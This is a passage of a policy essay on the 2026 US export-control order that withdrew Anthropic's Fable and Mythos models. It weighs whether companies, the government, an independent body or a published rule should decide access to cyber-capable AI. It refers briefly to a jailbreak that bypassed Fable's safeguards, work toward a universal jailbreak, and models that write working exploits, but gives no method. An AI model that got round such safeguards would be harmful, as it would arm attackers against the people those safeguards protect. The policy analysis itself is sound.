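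The government could have replied that one bypass within days of launch made others likely, especially after the UK AI Security Institute's progress toward a universal jailbreak. That is a reason to retest the safeguards quickly, and perhaps to pause Fable during the tests. It is a weaker reason to take Mythos away from vetted partners, who already had it with fewer safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak.

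Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported that over 40 people had signed by the first Sunday, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The number later rose to nearly 150. The signers argued that the government had taken the best models from defenders without a real risk to justify it. Stamos said that the alarm was about the ability to write a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw is real, and that only the Mythos models could go on to build a fully autonomous attack.

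Moussouris also warned, as Axios reported, that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier produces more false positives, which suggests she was right.

Some observers blamed Anthropic's marketing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps calling its product a munition should expect a government to believe it. This explains why officials took the jailbreak seriously, but they still had to find out whether it let users do anything dangerous.

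Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said the June order met none of these standards.

### Is using a model over the internet an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chipmaker can comply more easily than an AI company because it knows what it is shipping and to whom.

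Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown, a law firm, sees several difficulties. When a user in Toronto sends Fable a question, an answer crosses the border but the model stays on its server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department didn't already have it.

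The order's reach was also new. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick demanded a license for every foreign person in the world. His choice of that regulation was also odd, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

The government's view has some merit, but the reasoning behind it supports requiring a license only for certain outputs. The old opinions date from when cloud software stored files or did calculations. Someone who uses Mythos remotely can come away with a working exploit, which may be as valuable to a foreign spy agency as a piece of controlled equipment. Mayer Brown itself accepts that the public record gives a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence. Lutnick's order was broader and would have required a license even for a Canadian who wanted Fable to summarize a lease.

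In a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech.

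Courts had little chance to rule on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports Legion's claims that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, that it had a contractual right to use it, and that the order went beyond what export law allows. According to The Next Web (2026), Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction.

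The government withdrew the controls a week later, which left no order to vacate and probably made the case moot. Legion could invoke an established exception, under which a defendant can't end a lawsuit merely by stopping conduct it may well repeat. But a company that had its model back would have less reason to pay lawyers for a ruling. Export law also makes such suits hard, because it exempts the department's decisions from the main statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. This presumably explains why Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers.

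A customer brought the case, which suggests that a provider may accept an order it considers unlawful if it needs officials' goodwill for its next release. Anthropic chose to negotiate over Fable, and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate decision to label it a "supply chain risk".

### What the government has done since

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order calls for a voluntary framework. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before other trusted partners get it, and may work with the government to choose those partners. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, adds that developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no deadline for the answer and no defined standard, and part of the record is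 classified, so a developer has little basis for contesting the answer.

The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created a licensing system by order without a law authorizing it. But companies had seen what happened to Fable. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly.

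Critics from different political camps concluded that the framework isn't really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called it "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a preapproval system that companies can't really refuse. Lutnick's wording supports them. According to GovConWire, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

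In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reposted the story, which included a White House official's denial that the administration approves private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, because the administration could control access without a formal approval by asking a company to limit a launch and then saying when the limit can end.

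The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. A group of senators had just written to six officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the White House about access to AI models (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In September, a coalition that included the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute wrote to the administration about making the framework public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

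The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers, who is allowed to read it, or whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. A British hospital that wants to know whether it can rely on an American model next year would need all three answers.

The framework leaves out open models, so it does nothing to keep attackers from using Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said that it was never going to be the right tool for those models.

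Outsiders may also have less evidence with which to judge the government's decisions. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, had been told to stop publishing its findings. During the Fable dispute, the public heard CAISI's view from Anthropic, which wrote that the center's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate in its order.

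Since October the government has also formally reviewed each application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, a verified-access program. These reviews are easier to defend than the June order because agencies know things that Anthropic can't about firms that test power grids, and each decision affects one organization. Applicants can read Anthropic's requirements but not the government's, and Anthropic's guide doesn't explain what happens if the two reviewers disagree.

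Pre-release review can also delay defenders. If the government had held Mythos Preview for 30 days before any partner could use it, and Z.ai had not changed its own schedule, the partners would have lost about a fifth of their 20-week lead over GLM-5.3. The review adds no delay if it runs alongside tests the company would do anyway.

### Four possible deciders

The complaints about the government don't show that companies should choose alone. Members of Congress were already dissatisfied with that arrangement in May, when they asked the National Cyber Director to bring government and industry together and expand controlled access for trusted defenders (Office of Representative Latta, 2026). An independent body could choose instead, or software could apply a published rule to every applicant in the same way.

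| Test | Company | Government | Independent body | Automatic published rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model but not the intelligence on applicants | Has intelligence, may lack technical staff | Could have both, with clearances and model access | Limited to what its authors foresaw |
| Conflict of interest | Its customers, investors and sales | Its own hacking and its own defense | Depends on who pays | Arises when someone drafts the rule |
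| Political favoritism | Possible, to please officials | Greatest risk | Smaller, if officials can't dismiss its members | Smallest, if nobody can grant exceptions |
| Foreign users | Wants their business | Has weak reasons to protect them | Could give them a vote | Depends on the text |
| Legal review | Mainly contract and privacy law | Courts, but secrecy and speed get in the way | Good, if a law provides for appeals | Simple, if the rule is clear |

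The case of the Korean telecommunications company illustrates the **expertise** needed to decide who gets access. Anthropic gave the company access, apparently without knowing what the government suspected. The government had intelligence but published none of it, so we can't tell whether the suspicion was sound. An automatic rule, such as Anthropic's ban on companies majority-owned from unsupported countries, would have admitted any company below the 50% line, whatever its other ties. A body with security clearance could have read the intelligence and then heard the company's side, but it would also need engineers who understand the models, and they are scarce. In June, Axios reported doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had after several departures.

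Amazon's position shows how complicated a company's **conflicts of interest** can be. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was one of Glasswing's first partners, and reported the jailbreak that led to Fable's withdrawal from the market. It is now helping Anthropic write the industry's scale for judging jailbreaks. Glasswing's 12 launch partners were all American technology or financial firms. Anthropic had a good reason to pick them, because so many people depend on their software. But early access to Mythos is also a commercial advantage, and a company that grants it will struggle to prove that it didn't favor its best customers.

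Governments have conflicts of interest too. American agencies break into foreign computers as well as defend domestic ones, and they can no longer use a flaw once a defender abroad repairs it. An administration official also told Axios that models at Mythos level would have to go through the administration so that it could first make sure its own national security systems were hardened. That aim is reasonable, but it means the government would compete for early access with the hospitals and utilities it was choosing among.

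An independent body would need funding. If testing firms paid for it, they might set requirements that keep out new rivals, and if AI companies paid, it might hesitate to refuse their customers. A levy set by law would reduce both problems.

The evidence of political favoritism in the June case is mixed. Trump's advisers had attacked Anthropic as "woke" and "leftist", and officials dismissed an expert the company had consulted as a "radical Democrat". One source told Axios that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix", but a company's attitude shouldn't affect a test of software safety. But the administration also made OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, although Altman was on much better terms with the president. OpenAI could plan for a limited launch, while Anthropic had to pull a product that people were already using. Even so, the comparison is evidence against the idea that the government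 only wanted to punish one company.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that another administration might have done much the same. It worries more about what officials could do under secret rules. For example, they could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, and voters might never learn of it. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Publishing the criteria and the names of approved organizations would make such favoritism much harder to hide, though the list of names would also show attackers whose accounts to steal.

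**Foreign users** do worst when a single government decides, because they can't vote for it and its courts may not hear their cases. Companies at least want to sell abroad, and Anthropic had tried to add overseas partners before the government objected. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted by Kahn, thought it absurd to ban Britons from the best models while favoring sales of advanced chips to China. An international body could represent foreign defenders, but none exists, and the US government would be unlikely to let one make decisions about American models. A more realistic step would be to publish a list of countries whose vetted defenders qualify on the same terms as Americans. A hospital in Seoul could then plan ahead, but only if South Korea were on the list.

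For **legal review**, a clear published rule is best, because a judge only has to compare the applicant's file with the text. Government decisions can be hard to review even when the law allows it. The June order was confidential and was gone within 18 days. An independent body could be modeled on FINRA, a private organization under US government supervision that decides which firms may sell securities to the public. A firm it refuses can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and then to a federal court. FINRA may take 180 days to reach a first decision, and AI models can go out of date in that time, so an AI version would need much shorter deadlines.

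### Dividing the work

No decision-maker does well on every test, but their weaknesses differ enough that they can check one another. A published rule could settle most applications for defensive tools, where a mistake does limited harm. The AI company would apply the rule and examine unusual cases. The government could object to a named applicant based on intelligence, and an independent reviewer with security clearance could assess the objection. This arrangement would have suited the Korean company's case, because its access could have stopped during a short review without affecting the other partners.

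In 2024, Tom Reed and Edward Kembery, who had co-written the earlier call for "Model Access Governance", found that AI companies made access decisions in an ad hoc and opaque way. As a starting point, they suggested that each company add a published procedure for these decisions to its safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish guides for applicants, which partly do this. A fuller procedure would also explain how a company chooses partners that it approaches itself, when it tells the government about new ones, and what kind of jailbreak would make it pause a model. If Anthropic had published such a procedure, it and the administration could have argued in June about whether the company had followed it, and less about whether the company was taking the administration seriously.

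A company can still rewrite its own procedure when it becomes inconvenient, so critics want Congress to set the outer limits. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns against relying on the computing power used in training to decide which models such a law should cover, because developers can make a model more dangerous afterward without crossing a computing threshold. Computing power can serve as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

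The power would also need an expiry date. In American civil courts, a judge can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If Congress had set the same limit on emergency orders against AI models, the order of June 12 would have expired on June 26. To keep Fable off the market longer, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence, in a closed courtroom if necessary, and Anthropic could have answered with its tests of the other models.
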